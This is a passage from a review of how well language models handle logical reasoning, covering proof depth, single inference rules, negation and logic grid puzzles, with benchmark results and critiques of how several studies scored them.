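A proof can also be wider, with more premises in each step. The models did fairly well at picking one fact out of a longer "and" statement, perhaps because ordinary text contains many such lists, though GPT-3.5 did worse at this with short examples than with long ones. Building an "and" statement longer than those in the examples was harder, and only GPT-3.5 could do it.

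The researchers then left the tested rule out of the examples:

| Rule | Result without an example of the rule |
|---|---|
| Modus ponens | Models could use it to some extent |
| From A and B separately, conclude "A and B" | Models could use it |
| From "A and B", conclude A | Models could use it |
| From A, conclude "A or B" | Models could use it |
| Proof by cases | No model could use it |
| Proof by contradiction | No model could use it directly; GPT-3.5 used modus tollens instead |

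FLAN-T5 is a partial exception, because it could not learn most of these rules even with examples. The last two rules require a model to assume something for the sake of argument and drop the assumption later. The models did not seem to have learned to do this unprompted from pretraining on ordinary text.

The models did better on proofs that mixed several rules. In all but three experiments, examples that showed each rule separately worked about as well as mixed examples, and sometimes better. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had trouble when a proof combined four rules. In one case, GPT-3.5 had to prove that Polly is not a lempus. The correct proof supposes that she is a lempus, infers that she is a lorpus, and contradicts this with a rule about things that are not lorpuses. GPT-3.5 changed "lorpus" to "lempus" in that rule and reached the conclusion without supposing anything.

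### Plain chains in newer models

The models tested on Multi-LogiEval and by Saparov and colleagues all predate reasoning models such as o1. *When Reasoning Collapses* (Ikramullah, Majeed and colleagues, 2026), an AAAI student abstract, tested GPT-5 on CLUTRR, which asks how family members are related, and ProofWriter, an extension of RuleTaker. On ProofWriter, GPT-5 scored 90% at depth four when the prompt asked only for the answer. When the prompt allowed reasoning steps, it scored 20% at depth one and 0% at depth four.

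These figures are weak evidence. The study used 100 questions per dataset, or about 20 at each depth, so the 90% is compatible with a true rate from 70% to 97%. The 0% is suspicious because guessing would do better. Two other models also scored 0% on ProofWriter with both kinds of prompt, which suggests that the scoring method missed some answers. GPT-5 may also have reasoned internally before giving a "direct" answer.

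In other tests, strong models followed plain chains of moderate length almost perfectly. In *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (2026), GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini stayed at 99% accuracy or above up to depth 10. On one group of questions, Claude Sonnet 4 dipped to 96% at depth 7 but was back at 99.5% by depth 10.

*The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026) tested sixteen open-weight models on modus ponens chains of up to 128 steps, and most scored close to 100%. But the correct answer to these questions was always "True", so a model could have scored 100% without following the chain. In another part of the test, the premises contradicted one another and the expected answer was "Indeterminate". The models without reasoning training scored almost zero on that part. A tendency to answer "True" would also explain those scores.

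*How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses questions that list random equalities among up to 144 variables and ask whether two of the variables are equal. The answer is yes for some questions and no for others. The depth is the smallest number of equalities connecting the two variables. Without its reasoning mode, DeepSeek-V3.2 was wrong on about 4% of questions at depth 1, 58% at depth 2 and 85% at depth 3, while guessing would be wrong half the time. The model seems to have treated variables as unequal unless the text equated them directly, much like the model that Clark and colleagues trained only on depth-0 questions.

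The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 made errors on about 0.04% of questions at depth 3 and 0.78% at depth 7. The error rate grew about twentyfold, but it would have only slightly more than doubled if accuracy followed pⁿ, with a constant risk per step. Length may not be the only reason, since distant pairs occur mainly where there are few equalities and therefore few alternative routes. For GPT-5-mini and the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2, the error rate peaked at about 1%, even with 144 variables.

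### Chains with side branches

A chain is harder to follow when the model could take other paths. *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't* (Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured this difficulty by lookahead, the number of rounds of search a solver needs to identify the correct first step. A chain without branches has a lookahead of 1 however long it is, because only one first step is possible.

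The researchers generated graphs (networks of numbered points joined by one-way links) with 2 to 16 branches at the start. They asked models for a complete path from one point to another. They also turned the graphs into if-then rules about a person and asked for the next step of a proof.

On the graphs, accuracy dropped abruptly at a lookahead of around 100 to 200, or sooner when there were many branches. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini stayed accurate at longer lookaheads than the chat models, but their accuracy still fell to zero. On the proofs, the reasoning models failed at much shorter lookaheads, around 16 to 32. Their scores then hovered near chance, around 1/2 with two branches and 1/4 with four. The researchers could afford to run the larger model o3 at only a few settings. At lookaheads of 300 and 512, it was close to chance on the proofs, and on the graphs it scored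 10% with two branches and zero with more.

A shortage of tokens does not explain these failures. In the graph test, R1 and o3-mini rarely reached their output limits, and they wrote less as the problems became very hard. Token limits had been proposed as an explanation for a similar collapse that *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) reported on puzzles, some of which need exponentially more moves as they get larger.

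Rameshkumar and colleagues read R1's reasoning on 20 large graphs for which it wrongly reported that no path existed. In 15 cases it overlooked a link in the prompt, and in five it missed one of the branches at the start. It then continued correctly along the wrong branch. When R1 gave a wrong path instead, it had usually invented a link.

Accuracy also fell on long chains without branches, where there was only one path to follow. But when the prompt listed the links of such a chain in order, every model had nearly perfect accuracy. So much of the difficulty was in finding the next link in a long, shuffled list.

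### Carrying out a long plan

Sinha and colleagues removed the need for planning. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then supplied words one at a time and asked for a running total. Most models got the first step right almost every time. But without a chain of thought, even the best model in the first experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being correct after 15 turns.

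Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, whereas p is constant in the formula. To find out why, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns. With a fully correct record, very large models were still almost perfect at turn 100. When the researchers inserted wrong totals into the models' earlier answers, accuracy at turn 100 fell, and it fell further with more wrong totals. The effect was no smaller in larger models, but Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were unaffected.

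The researchers then gave the models all the words at once and looked for the longest list each could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without a chain of thought, even the very large models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not handle more than six words. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. Under the pⁿ formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about 99.99% accuracy per step.

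Addition is easier than deduction, though, because the model can add the numbers in any order or in groups, while a proof step often depends on the one before it. The result shows that a reasoning model can reliably carry out thousands of simple operations, but not that it could find or follow a proof of that length.

### Where frontier models begin to fail

Two 2026 studies test newer models on deeper proofs. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a model four candidate conclusions, only one of which is provable. The other three have proofs with a single missing or altered premise, so the model has to check each candidate in detail. The hardest version combines "and", "or", "not" and "for all", and the researchers ran 30 questions at each depth.

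*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, 2026) tests models on questions written in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. Each program consists of facts and rules, and the model must decide whether a given statement is provable from them. Half the statements are provable, and there are 200 questions at each depth. Each conclusion has only one rule that could establish it, so the model never has to choose between routes.

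| Test | Model | Result as depth increases |
|---|---|---|
| Four candidates (chance 25%) | GPT-4o | Near chance by depth 8 |
| Four candidates | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Near chance by depth 20 |
| Four candidates | GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2.5 | Marked decline beyond depth 12 |
| Four candidates | Qwen3.5-397B | Marked decline beyond depth 12, but still above chance at depth 32 |
| Prolog (chance 50%) | GPT-5.5 | High accuracy up to depth 16, then 67% at depth 20 |
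| Prolog | Claude Opus 4.7 | Sharp fall between depths 14 and 16; near chance at depth 22 |
| Prolog | Most of the six other models | Near chance beyond depth 10 |

A model with only 4 billion parameters scored 40% on the four-candidate test at depth 28 after reinforcement learning on questions of the same kind. Of the six larger models, only Qwen3.5-397B matched it.

A depth-20 question in the Prolog test takes far more than 20 steps, because many rules have two or more conditions and each condition needs its own proof. The median program has 95 rules at depth 10, 1,820 at depth 20 and about 2,400 at depth 22, along with thousands of facts. If GPT-5.5 solved a third of the depth-20 questions and guessed the rest, it would score 67%. Under the pⁿ formula, solving that third would still require an accuracy of about 99.94% per rule.

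Deeper programs are also longer, so Al-Negheimish and colleagues ran a control in which they asked four open-weight models about statements at different depths within the same program. Average accuracy fell from 86% at depth 0 to 68% at depth 10. The same models had scored 99% at depth 0 on short programs, so both proof depth and text length reduced accuracy. The control does not isolate depth completely, because a deeper statement also needs more of the program's rules.

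When the models failed, they mostly answered that a statement was unprovable. At depth 22, DeepSeek-V4-Pro rejected 97 of the 100 provable statements, claiming that the program lacked support that it actually contained. GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 of the unprovable ones, but its reasoning summary identified the missing fact in only 34 cases. R1 made similar oversights on large graphs, where the link it needed was usually in the prompt.

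## Which single inferences go wrong, and is negation the cause?

A chain of reasoning can also fail because it includes a kind of inference that the model often gets wrong. To find out which kinds, Parmar and colleagues built LogicBench so that each question needs only one inference rule. They tested five models in early 2024 and concluded that rules with negated premises were especially hard.

### One rule at a time

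LogicBench covers 25 patterns of inference: eight from propositional logic, nine from first-order logic and eight from default reasoning. These are the propositional rules:

| Rule | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical syllogism | If p then q; if q then r | If p then r |
| Commutation | p or q | q or p |
| Material implication | If p then q | Not p, or q |
| Constructive dilemma | If p then q; if r then s; p or r | q or s |
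| Disjunctive syllogism | p or q; not p | q |
| Bidirectional dilemma | If p then q; if r then s; p or not s | q or not r |
| Destructive dilemma | If p then q; if r then s; not q or not s | Not p or not r |
| Modus tollens | If p then q; not q | Not p |

The first-order part applies six of these to general statements such as "if someone is exhausted, they will rest". It adds modus ponens and two rules for moving between a general statement and a particular case.

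The researchers made the questions in three stages. GPT-3.5 first wrote everyday sentences for each rule, such as "Liam finished his work early" and "He will order pizza for dinner", and a program produced their negations. The researchers then used templates to join the sentences into premises, which GPT-3.5 rewrote as a short story. Finally, they added questions to each story.

Liam's story tests modus tollens. If he finishes work early, he will order pizza. On this day he decides against pizza, so he did not finish early. The yes/no version asks whether the story implies this conclusion (yes) and whether it implies the opposite (no). The four-option version offers the same conclusion alongside three wrong ones: that Sarah had already ordered Chinese takeout, that Rebecca finished her work early, and that Liam decided on sushi.

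Each rule has 20 stories, which gives 500 four-option questions and 1,520 yes/no questions. When the conclusion has two parts, as in "q or s", the program negates each part in turn to make four yes/no questions, and usually only one has the answer "yes".

About 15% of GPT-3.5's stories gave away the conclusion and about 8% lacked a premise. The researchers corrected these by hand, but the paper's appendix still includes a version of Liam's story in which he *had* finished early, which contradicts the expected answer.

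The models were GPT-4, ChatGPT, Gemini Pro and two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. The prompts asked for step-by-step reasoning but contained no solved examples, and each score is an average over three wordings of the prompt. On propositional logic, GPT-4 scored 89.58% on the four-option questions but 63.98% on the yes/no questions whose answer was "yes". On those yes/no questions, it scored 84.75% for hypothetical syllogism, 59.05% for modus tollens and 42.40% for destructive dilemma.

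Parmar and colleagues attributed the low scores to negated premises and the length of the dilemma rules. Two other scores seem to contradict this. GPT-4 scored 100% on disjunctive syllogism, which has a negated premise, but 60.71% on commutation, which has only one short premise and no negation.

### What the "yes" scores measure

The paper calls these figures the accuracy for the "yes" label, but they do not fit the usual meaning of that term, which is the share of valid conclusions that the model accepted. With 20 valid conclusions per rule and three prompts, that share would have to be a multiple of 1/60, or about 1.67 percentage points. The four-option scores fit this pattern, but "yes" scores such as 84.75% and 42.40% do not.

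The scores fit precision instead, which is the share of the model's "yes" answers that were right. In a separate run with solved examples in the prompt, Llama-2 scored 25.3% for "yes" and 100% for "no" on the 80 hypothetical syllogism questions. A model would get exactly these scores if 20 of its 79 "yes" answers and its only "no" answer were right.

When only one of a rule's four questions has the answer "yes", a model that always says "yes" has a precision of 25%, and a model that answers at random averages the same. In the main test, Llama-2's "yes" scores were within half a percentage point of 25% on five of the six propositional rules of this kind, so its answers on those rules carried almost no information about whether the conclusion was valid. Random answers would score 75% for "no" on these rules, so guessing alone would produce a higher score for "no" than for "yes". Every model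 did better on "no" than on "yes", and the researchers took this as a sign that models recognise contradictions more easily than valid conclusions.

If the published figures are precisions, one can estimate how many valid conclusions a model accepted. Suppose a rule has T questions, of which V have the answer "yes". The model answers "yes" a times, its "yes" answers are right with frequency P, and its "no" answers are right with frequency Q. Then

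aP + (T − a)(1 − Q) = V

because the model either accepts a valid conclusion or wrongly rejects it. For disjunctive syllogism, T is 40, V is 20, P is 1 and Q is 0.80, so a is 15. GPT-4 accepted about 15 of the 20 valid conclusions. Its score of 100% means only that it never accepted an invalid one.

The same calculation for the other rules gives a different ranking from the published one:

| GPT-4, propositional logic (%) | Negated premise | Published "yes" score | Valid conclusions accepted (estimate) | Four-option accuracy |
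|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical syllogism | No | 84.75 | 100 | 100.00 |
| Commutation | No | 60.71 | 97 | 100.00 |
| Material implication | No | 39.72 | 85 | 73.33 |
| Constructive dilemma | No | 66.12 | 80 | 100.00 |
| Disjunctive syllogism | Yes | 100.00 | 75 | 95.00 |
| Bidirectional dilemma | Yes | 59.06 | 65 | 83.33 |
| Destructive dilemma | Yes | 42.40 | 60 | 88.33 |
| Modus tollens | Yes | 59.05 | 44 | 76.67 |
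| Average | | 63.98 | 76 | 89.58 |

The estimates are rough because the published figures average three prompts, and the modus tollens estimate is the least certain. But about half of the apparent gap between the yes/no and four-option versions disappears when both columns show how often GPT-4 recognised the valid conclusion.

### Does negation explain the pattern?

The recalculated figures support Parmar and colleagues' claim better than their own table does. GPT-4 accepted conclusions least often for the four rules with a negated premise. The first-order rules show the same split, with estimated acceptance rates of 42% to 57% for rules with a negated premise and 68% to 98% for the rest. Commutation no longer looks like an exception. GPT-4 accepted nearly all its valid conclusions but scored low because it also accepted about a fifth of the invalid ones.

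Length does not explain the difference. The three dilemma rules all have three premises, a conclusion with "or" in it, and four questions per story. GPT-4 accepted about 80% of valid conclusions for constructive dilemma, which has no negation, and 60% to 65% for the two dilemmas with negation. In the first-order part, modus ponens and modus tollens both have two premises and two questions per story, but the estimates are 94% for modus ponens and 45% for modus tollens. Commutation shows that conclusions with "or" are not hard in themselves either.

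However, modus tollens differs from modus ponens in direction as well as in negation, since it reasons backwards from the missing consequence to the missing condition. One of GPT-4's published errors suggests that direction was part of the difficulty. James's mother has told him that he will catch a cold if he forgets his sweater, and he does not catch one. GPT-4 answered that this did not show he had remembered the sweater, because he might have had a strong immune system or spent little time outdoors. The answer accepted that James had no cold, but it treated the warning as a tendency rather than a strict rule. That is a sensible reading of such a warning, but the question intends it as a strict premise.

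Other stories are faulty in ways that make a rejection correct. In one, Elijah will get a raise if he has a new job, but he "would not be receiving the raise he had anticipated". GPT-4 pointed out that he might have received a different raise. In a first-order example of disjunctive syllogism, the story states only that someone visits a museum or someone visits a park, when the premise should be that *everyone* visits one or the other. It then states that Jill cannot go to a museum. The expected answer is "yes", she can visit a park, but that doesn't follow from the story.

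Faulty labels can also make a model seem to answer "yes" too often. In the published example of material implication, Rohan has forgotten his lunch, and if he forgets his lunch he will not eat at school. One question asks whether at least one of two statements must be true: that Rohan forgot his lunch, or that he will eat at school. The first statement is given in the story, so the correct answer is "yes", but the label is "no". Another of the example's four questions is mislabelled in the same way. These errors may help explain GPT-4's low "yes" score on that rule.

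On the four-option questions, negation makes much less difference. GPT-4 averaged 86% on propositional rules with a negated premise and 93% on the others, and the first-order averages were 92% and 93%. But these questions are easy to answer without the rule. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 to write irrelevant wrong options, sometimes with another person's name, and saw models reach the answer by elimination. For example, a model can choose "Liam didn't finish his work early" because the story never mentions Sarah or Rebecca, who appear in the wrong options.

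The recalculation also reverses the order of the three kinds of logic. GPT-4's published "yes" averages are 64% for propositional logic, 83% for first-order logic and 85% for default reasoning, but the estimated shares of valid conclusions it accepted are about 76%, 69% and 52%. Parmar and colleagues suggested that models see more simple general statements than propositional ones in training, and that default reasoning comes naturally because its examples come from ordinary language. These explanations may be unnecessary. Some of the default conclusions are also doubtful. In one story, most birds migrate south and hummingbirds do not, and the expected conclusion is that all other birds do. GPT-4 accepted only about a fifth of the conclusions of this type.

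Three graduate students answered questions on a sample of 50 stories. On four-option questions, they scored 100% on propositional logic, 97% on first-order logic and 62% on default reasoning. Their yes/no scores make sense only if they measure accuracy rather than precision and the "yes" and "no" columns were swapped. If so, the students accepted 85% of the valid propositional conclusions and 91% of the valid first-order ones. That would still put them ahead of GPT-4, but on propositional logic by about 10 points rather than 20.

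Models did better with plainer wording. GPT-3.5 used modus tollens on Saparov and colleagues' template sentences without having seen an example of it. GPT-4 scored 89% on Multi-LogiEval's single-rule propositional questions. *LogicAsker* (2024), an automatic test built from 34 basic skills in propositional and predicate logic, reports 92% for GPT-4o, rising to 97% with LogicAsker's test cases.

### Early tests of "not"

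LogicBench varies the rule, so it can test negation only by comparing different kinds of question. A more direct method is to add or remove a negation and see whether the answer changes as it should. *Language models are not naysayers* (Truong, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) uses several datasets that do this. In one, the model completes sentences such as "An expectorant isn't a type of …". The error score is the share of the probability on the model's top predictions that falls on words listed as wrong, such as "medicine".

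Larger models made more of these errors. Among the GPT-Neo models, the smallest, with 125 million parameters, did best. The error score was 0.083 for the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, 0.172 for GPT-3 and 0.195 for InstructGPT. When the prompt first stated that an expectorant *is* a type of medicine, errors rose sharply, which suggests the models were repeating what they had just read.

This does not show that larger models understand "not" less well, since a small model may avoid "medicine" simply because it has never learned what an expectorant is. Kim, Koo and Lim make a related criticism in *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies*, arguing that earlier research could not clearly separate errors caused by negation from those caused by missing knowledge.

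Truong and colleagues also asked models whether one sentence followed from another. Here size made almost no difference among the GPT-Neo models, and most scores were at or below chance. Training to follow instructions helped much more. On one set of questions with two possible answers, GPT-3 scored 53% and InstructGPT 77%. FLAN-T5-XXL, also trained on instructions, matched InstructGPT's score with about one sixteenth of GPT-3's parameters.

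InstructGPT failed on questions where negation reverses the direction of an inference. Someone who owns a dog must own a mammal, but someone who doesn't own a dog might still own a mammal, such as a cat. InstructGPT scored 47% on these questions, slightly below chance, and 40% when told in the prompt that they involved negation. The researchers cautioned that their findings might not hold for newer models, because ChatGPT did well on difficult examples in a small trial.

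*Assessing Step-by-Step Reasoning against Lexical Negation* (Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) tested negating prefixes instead of the word "not". A question might ask whether a sentence about a player performing an action is plausible. The prompt supplies the reasoning, which names the player's sport and the sport in which the action happens, and leaves the model to answer "yes" or "no". The sentence is plausible if the sports match. Asking whether it is *implausible* reverses the answer.

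The researchers compared four versions of this task in 14 models, with three solved examples in each prompt. These are some results for the sports questions:

| Accuracy (%) | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA-65B | LLaMA-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people and sports, "plausible" | 99.0 | 99.7 | 99.8 | 99.8 |
| Invented people and sports, "plausible" | 56.7 | 59.8 | 89.0 | 84.9 |
| Invented, "implausible" in both examples and question | 92.3 | 72.8 | 90.7 | 99.0 |
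| Invented, "plausible" in examples, "implausible" in question | 66.6 | 36.6 | 22.8 | 4.9 |

LLaMA-30B got only 4.9% right because it almost always gave the answer that would have been right for "plausible", as though the prefix "im-" were not there. Guessing would have scored far higher, and the model answered "no" about half the time, so it was not stuck on one answer. When the examples also used "implausible", it got 99.0% right. It had apparently learned from the examples which kind of reasoning goes with which answer, and kept to that when the question changed.

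GPT-4's results are harder to attribute to negation. It did much better on invented sports when the examples and question both said "implausible" than when both said "plausible". In the "plausible" version it answered "no" 94% of the time, so it seems to have struggled mainly to accept any statement about an invented sport as plausible.

### Do current models still ignore "not"?

In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found that recent models still often give the same answer when a question is negated. They took questions from six benchmarks and inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means", so that "What is the capital of Spain?" became "What is not the capital of Spain?" For questions a model had originally answered correctly, they counted how often it gave a different answer to the negated version.

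GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 48.0% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 in 60.3%. The six open models ranged from 28.9% for Llama 3.1 8B to 62.6% for Gemma 3 27B. On SynthWorlds, one of the two logical-reasoning benchmarks, Luna reached only 31.6% and Sonnet 5 only 34.9%. When models changed their answer, they nearly always chose something of the right type, such as another city.

These questions are strange, though, because almost any answer is correct. Asked for something that is not the capital of Spain, a reader may well suspect a slip and answer "Madrid" to be helpful. The pattern of errors suggests that this is not the whole explanation, because models repeated the original answer more often when they had been more confident of it, and when it was the answer they favoured for negated questions in general.

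Yoon and colleagues traced how "not" affects the computation inside four open models. In Gemma 3 12B, negation changed the model's internal state in much the same direction whatever the question. Removing that change restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of the cases where the model had correctly switched away from it. The change weakened the original answer, such as "Madrid", and strengthened a favoured alternative, such as "Paris". An original answer with strong enough support can still remain the model's answer.

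*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) also found that models can register a negation internally and still answer wrongly. Most of the open models it tested were almost perfect on affirmative prompts and significantly worse on negated ones, yet the negation consistently shifted their internal preference between the two possible answers. The paper traces the errors to late attention layers, which draw on earlier words and favour simple shortcuts. Switching off those layers greatly improved accuracy.

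### Negation in yes/no questions

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, July 2026) tested 29 models on short inferences with words such as "might", "probably" and "must". In one prompt, the premise is that Savir must be at the party, and the question is whether it is true that he will probably be there. The correct answer is "yes", but it becomes "no" if the question begins "Is it false that". The benchmark has 14,320 prompts covering ten valid patterns and three invalid ones, such as concluding that two people will probably both come because each of them probably will.

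Many models leaned towards one answer whatever the question. The "competence floor" keeps this bias from inflating the scores by taking the lower of a model's accuracies on questions whose answer is "yes" and questions whose answer is "no". A model that always gives the same answer gets zero, and random guessing gets 0.5. Only nine models exceeded 0.5. The highest was Gemma 4 31B at 0.675, while Claude Opus 4.7 reached 0.570 and GPT-5.4-mini 0.455. Negation was not the main reason so few models passed, since only ten passed on affirmative questions alone.

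The wording of the negation did matter a great deal, especially for the stronger models. The researchers compared questions beginning "Is it incorrect that" or "Is it invalid to conclude that" with versions that used "not correct" and "not valid":

| Accuracy (%) | Affirmative, valid inference | Affirmative, invalid inference | "Incorrect" or "invalid" | "Not correct" or "not valid" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
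| Gemma 4 31B | 97.7 | 98.0 | 91.5 | 37.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.4 | 64.8 | 78.5 | 17.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.2 | 87.0 | 78.1 | 20.8 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67.1 | 88.7 | 63.2 | 29.8 |

The drop in the last column probably has more to do with English usage than with logic. Answering "yes" to "Is it not correct that Savir might come?" usually means that he might. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity, but they mark "yes" as wrong when the inference is valid. If they instead counted "yes" as agreement with the statement, Sonnet's score would rise from 17.5% to 82.5% and Opus's from 20.8% to 79.2%, close to their scores with the unambiguous prefixes.

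Some of the other labels are doubtful too. Given "Savir might be at the party", the benchmark expects "yes" to the question "Is it *false* that it is probable that Savir will be at the party?" The premise doesn't imply that he probably will be there, but it doesn't rule that out either. Asking "Is it *invalid to conclude* that" avoids the problem, and on the questions with "valid" and "invalid" Gemma 4 31B's accuracy rounds to 100%. Opus rejected 87.0% of the invalid inferences in affirmative questions but scored only 24.8% on the negated versions, so its floor of 0.570 probably understates its ability.

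The benchmark also doesn't measure extended reasoning, because the researchers turned off chain of thought wherever they could and read only the first word of each answer.

### Prohibitions and permissions

Hasan and colleagues cite an audit that reported a more alarming effect. *When Prohibitions Become Permissions* (Elkins and Chun, 2026) collected about 27,000 decisions from 16 models on 14 ethical dilemmas. In one dilemma, a repairman cannot afford surgery that might save his daughter from permanent disability, but he could easily rob a store to pay for it. Models had to agree or disagree with one of two statements, either that he should rob the store or that he should not. Disagreeing with the second statement counts as endorsing the robbery, so a consistent model would endorse it equally often under both wordings.

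| Average endorsement of the action (%) | "Should" | "Should not" |
|---|---|---|
| Four open models | 24 | 77 |
| Eight US commercial models | 25 | 34 |
| Four Chinese commercial models | 37 | 21 |

Elkins and Chun conclude that the open models turn prohibitions into permissions, but a habit of answering "disagree" would produce the same figures. An endorsement rate of 24% for "should" means that these models disagreed with the statement 76% of the time, and a rate of 77% for "should not" means that they disagreed 77% of the time. This is still a serious failure, because the "not" made almost no difference to their answers on average. These four models are also very small, with 1 to 4 billion parameters.

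The commercial models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, were more consistent. The paper describes the Chinese models' fall from 37% to 21% as a move in the correct direction, but by its own measure the correct result is no change, and the US models changed less.

A more complicated pair of statements produced larger swings. The first says that the repairman should save his daughter even if it means he must rob the store, and the second says that he should *not* save her if it means he must rob the store. Endorsement of the robbery rose from 31% with the first wording to 100% with the second in the open models, from 32% to 57% in the US models and from 39% to 44% in the Chinese models. Disagreeing with the second statement counts as endorsing the robbery, but the "not" applies to saving the daughter, so a model may disagree simply because the statement denies her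 help.

In the audit, Grok 4.1's answers varied 52% less between the different wordings when it used reasoning than when it didn't. Elkins and Chun found that even the best reasoning models had some trouble with the more complicated statements.

Negation seems to be a smaller problem for current reasoning models in ordinary deduction. DeepSeek-R1 made no errors on Zhou and colleagues' PrOntoQA questions, although many PrOntoQA proofs end in a negated property. *LogiConBench* (2026) describes older tests of logical consistency, most of which include negation, as saturated for frontier models. The newest models' remaining failures come mainly from questions with an odd or ambiguous "not" and from tests that allow no reasoning before the answer.

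## What happens when many constraints must hold at once?

In a logic grid puzzle every clue has to hold at the same time, whereas a proof can leave most of its premises unused. An answer that fits nine clues may still contradict the tenth. Lin and colleagues built the ZebraLogic benchmark to measure how well language models solve these puzzles as the puzzles get larger. In the first version of their study, from February 2025, the best model solved 81.0% of the puzzles overall but only 42.5% of the largest ones. In July, the month the study appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML, the developer of a new model reported 95.0% on the same benchmark.

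### A puzzle with three houses

A ZebraLogic puzzle has N houses, numbered from left to right, and M attributes, such as the occupant's name, favourite drink and hobby. Each attribute has N possible values, and each value belongs to exactly one house. The solver has to fill in a grid of N × M cells.

The published example has three houses and three attributes. The names are Eric, Peter and Arnold, the drinks are milk, water and tea, and the hobbies are photography, cooking and gardening. There are six clues:

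1. Arnold does not live in house 1.
2. Eric drinks milk.
3. The photographer does not live in house 1.
4. The cook lives directly to the left of the milk drinker.
5. Arnold drinks water.
6. The milk drinker does not live in house 2.

The first three clues together do not settle any cell, so it is better to start with a later one. Clue 4 says the milk drinker has a neighbour to the left, so the milk drinker cannot live in house 1. Clue 6 rules out house 2, which leaves house 3. Eric drinks milk (clue 2), so he lives in house 3, and the cook lives next door in house 2 (clue 4).

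Arnold cannot live in house 1 (clue 1) or in Eric's house, so he lives in house 2 and Peter lives in house 1. Arnold drinks water (clue 5), which leaves tea for Peter. The photographer does not live in house 1 (clue 3), and the person in house 2 cooks, so Eric is the photographer and Peter is the gardener.

| | House 1 | House 2 | House 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Peter | Arnold | Eric |
| Drink | tea | water | milk |
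| Hobby | gardening | cooking | photography |

Every step here follows from what the solver already knows, so the solver never has to guess. But if any one of the six clues were removed, the puzzle would have at least two solutions.

### Generating the puzzles

A program makes each puzzle starting from the answer. It picks the attributes, always including the name, and fills the grid at random. It then uses a fixed set of patterns to list the clues that are true of that grid. A clue may place a value in a particular house or relate two values. For example, two values may share a house, one may be somewhere to the left of the other, or one or two houses may separate them.

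This list contains far more clues than a solver needs. The program removes one at random, though it tends to pick the simplest clues, such as those that place a value in a house outright, which helps keep the puzzles hard. It then tests whether the remaining clues still allow only one solution, and puts the clue back if they don't. It repeats this until every remaining clue is necessary. The published pseudocode would stop after the first successful removal, but the text describes the full procedure, and the example fits the text because every clue in the example is necessary.

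The benchmark has 1,000 puzzles, 40 of each size from 2 × 2 to 6 × 6, with an average of 10.4 clues per puzzle. Each puzzle has exactly one solution, so any grid that satisfies all the clues is correct, and a solver can check an answer without an answer key.

### Two measures of difficulty

The search space is the set of all grids that use each value once, before the solver applies any clues. One attribute can be arranged across N houses in N! ways, where N! means N × (N − 1) × … × 1, and the M attributes vary independently. The number of grids is therefore

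(N!)^M

The example has (3!)³ = 6³ = 216 possible grids. A puzzle with six houses and six attributes has 720⁶, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁷. Adding houses enlarges the search space much faster than adding attributes. A puzzle with two houses and six attributes has 64 possible grids, while one with six houses and two attributes has 518,400, although both have twelve cells to fill.

The size of the search space doesn't take into account the clues, which may make a large puzzle easy. Lin and colleagues therefore added a second measure based on Z3, a program that searches for values that satisfy a set of logical formulas. Z3 tries an assignment and works out its consequences. If it reaches a contradiction, called a conflict, it records the cause and backtracks. In the example, a solver that started by putting Eric in house 1 would have to put the milk there too. The cook would then have to live to the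 left of house 1, where there is no house, so the solver would record a conflict and undo the guess.

The researchers ran Z3 on each puzzle 32 times and averaged the number of conflicts. Puzzles with no conflicts usually need only straightforward deduction, while those with many need a lot of backtracking. The count depends partly on Z3's strategy, so a person or model that starts from a better clue might need fewer guesses.

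Puzzles of this kind are NP-complete in general, which means that checking a proposed grid is quick but no known method solves every puzzle quickly. The proof relies on Latin squares, grids where each symbol appears once in every row and column. Deciding whether a partly filled Latin square has a completion is NP-complete, and one can rewrite any such problem as a house puzzle in which the rows become attributes and the columns become houses. Some clues fix the cells already filled, and others keep a symbol from appearing twice in a column.

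Lin and colleagues infer that the number of tokens a model needs may grow exponentially with puzzle size. This is reasonable for very large puzzles. But NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases as size increases without limit, so it does not show that any particular model cannot solve a puzzle with six houses.

### Where accuracy fell

Each model received one solved example and then had to write its reasoning and its grid in a fixed format. A puzzle counted as solved only if every cell was right. The researchers grouped the sizes by search space, with boundaries at a thousand, a million and ten billion grids:

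| Accuracy (%) | Small (320 puzzles) | Medium (280) | Large (200) | X-Large (200) | All puzzles | Single cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 97.2 | 92.1 | 78.0 | 42.5 | 81.0 | 78.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.4 | 95.7 | 73.5 | 28.5 | 78.7 | 80.5 |
| o1-preview | 98.1 | 88.2 | 59.5 | 17.0 | 71.4 | 75.1 |
| o1-mini | 87.5 | 76.8 | 39.0 | 12.0 | 59.7 | 70.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.7 | 28.9 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 36.2 | 54.3 |
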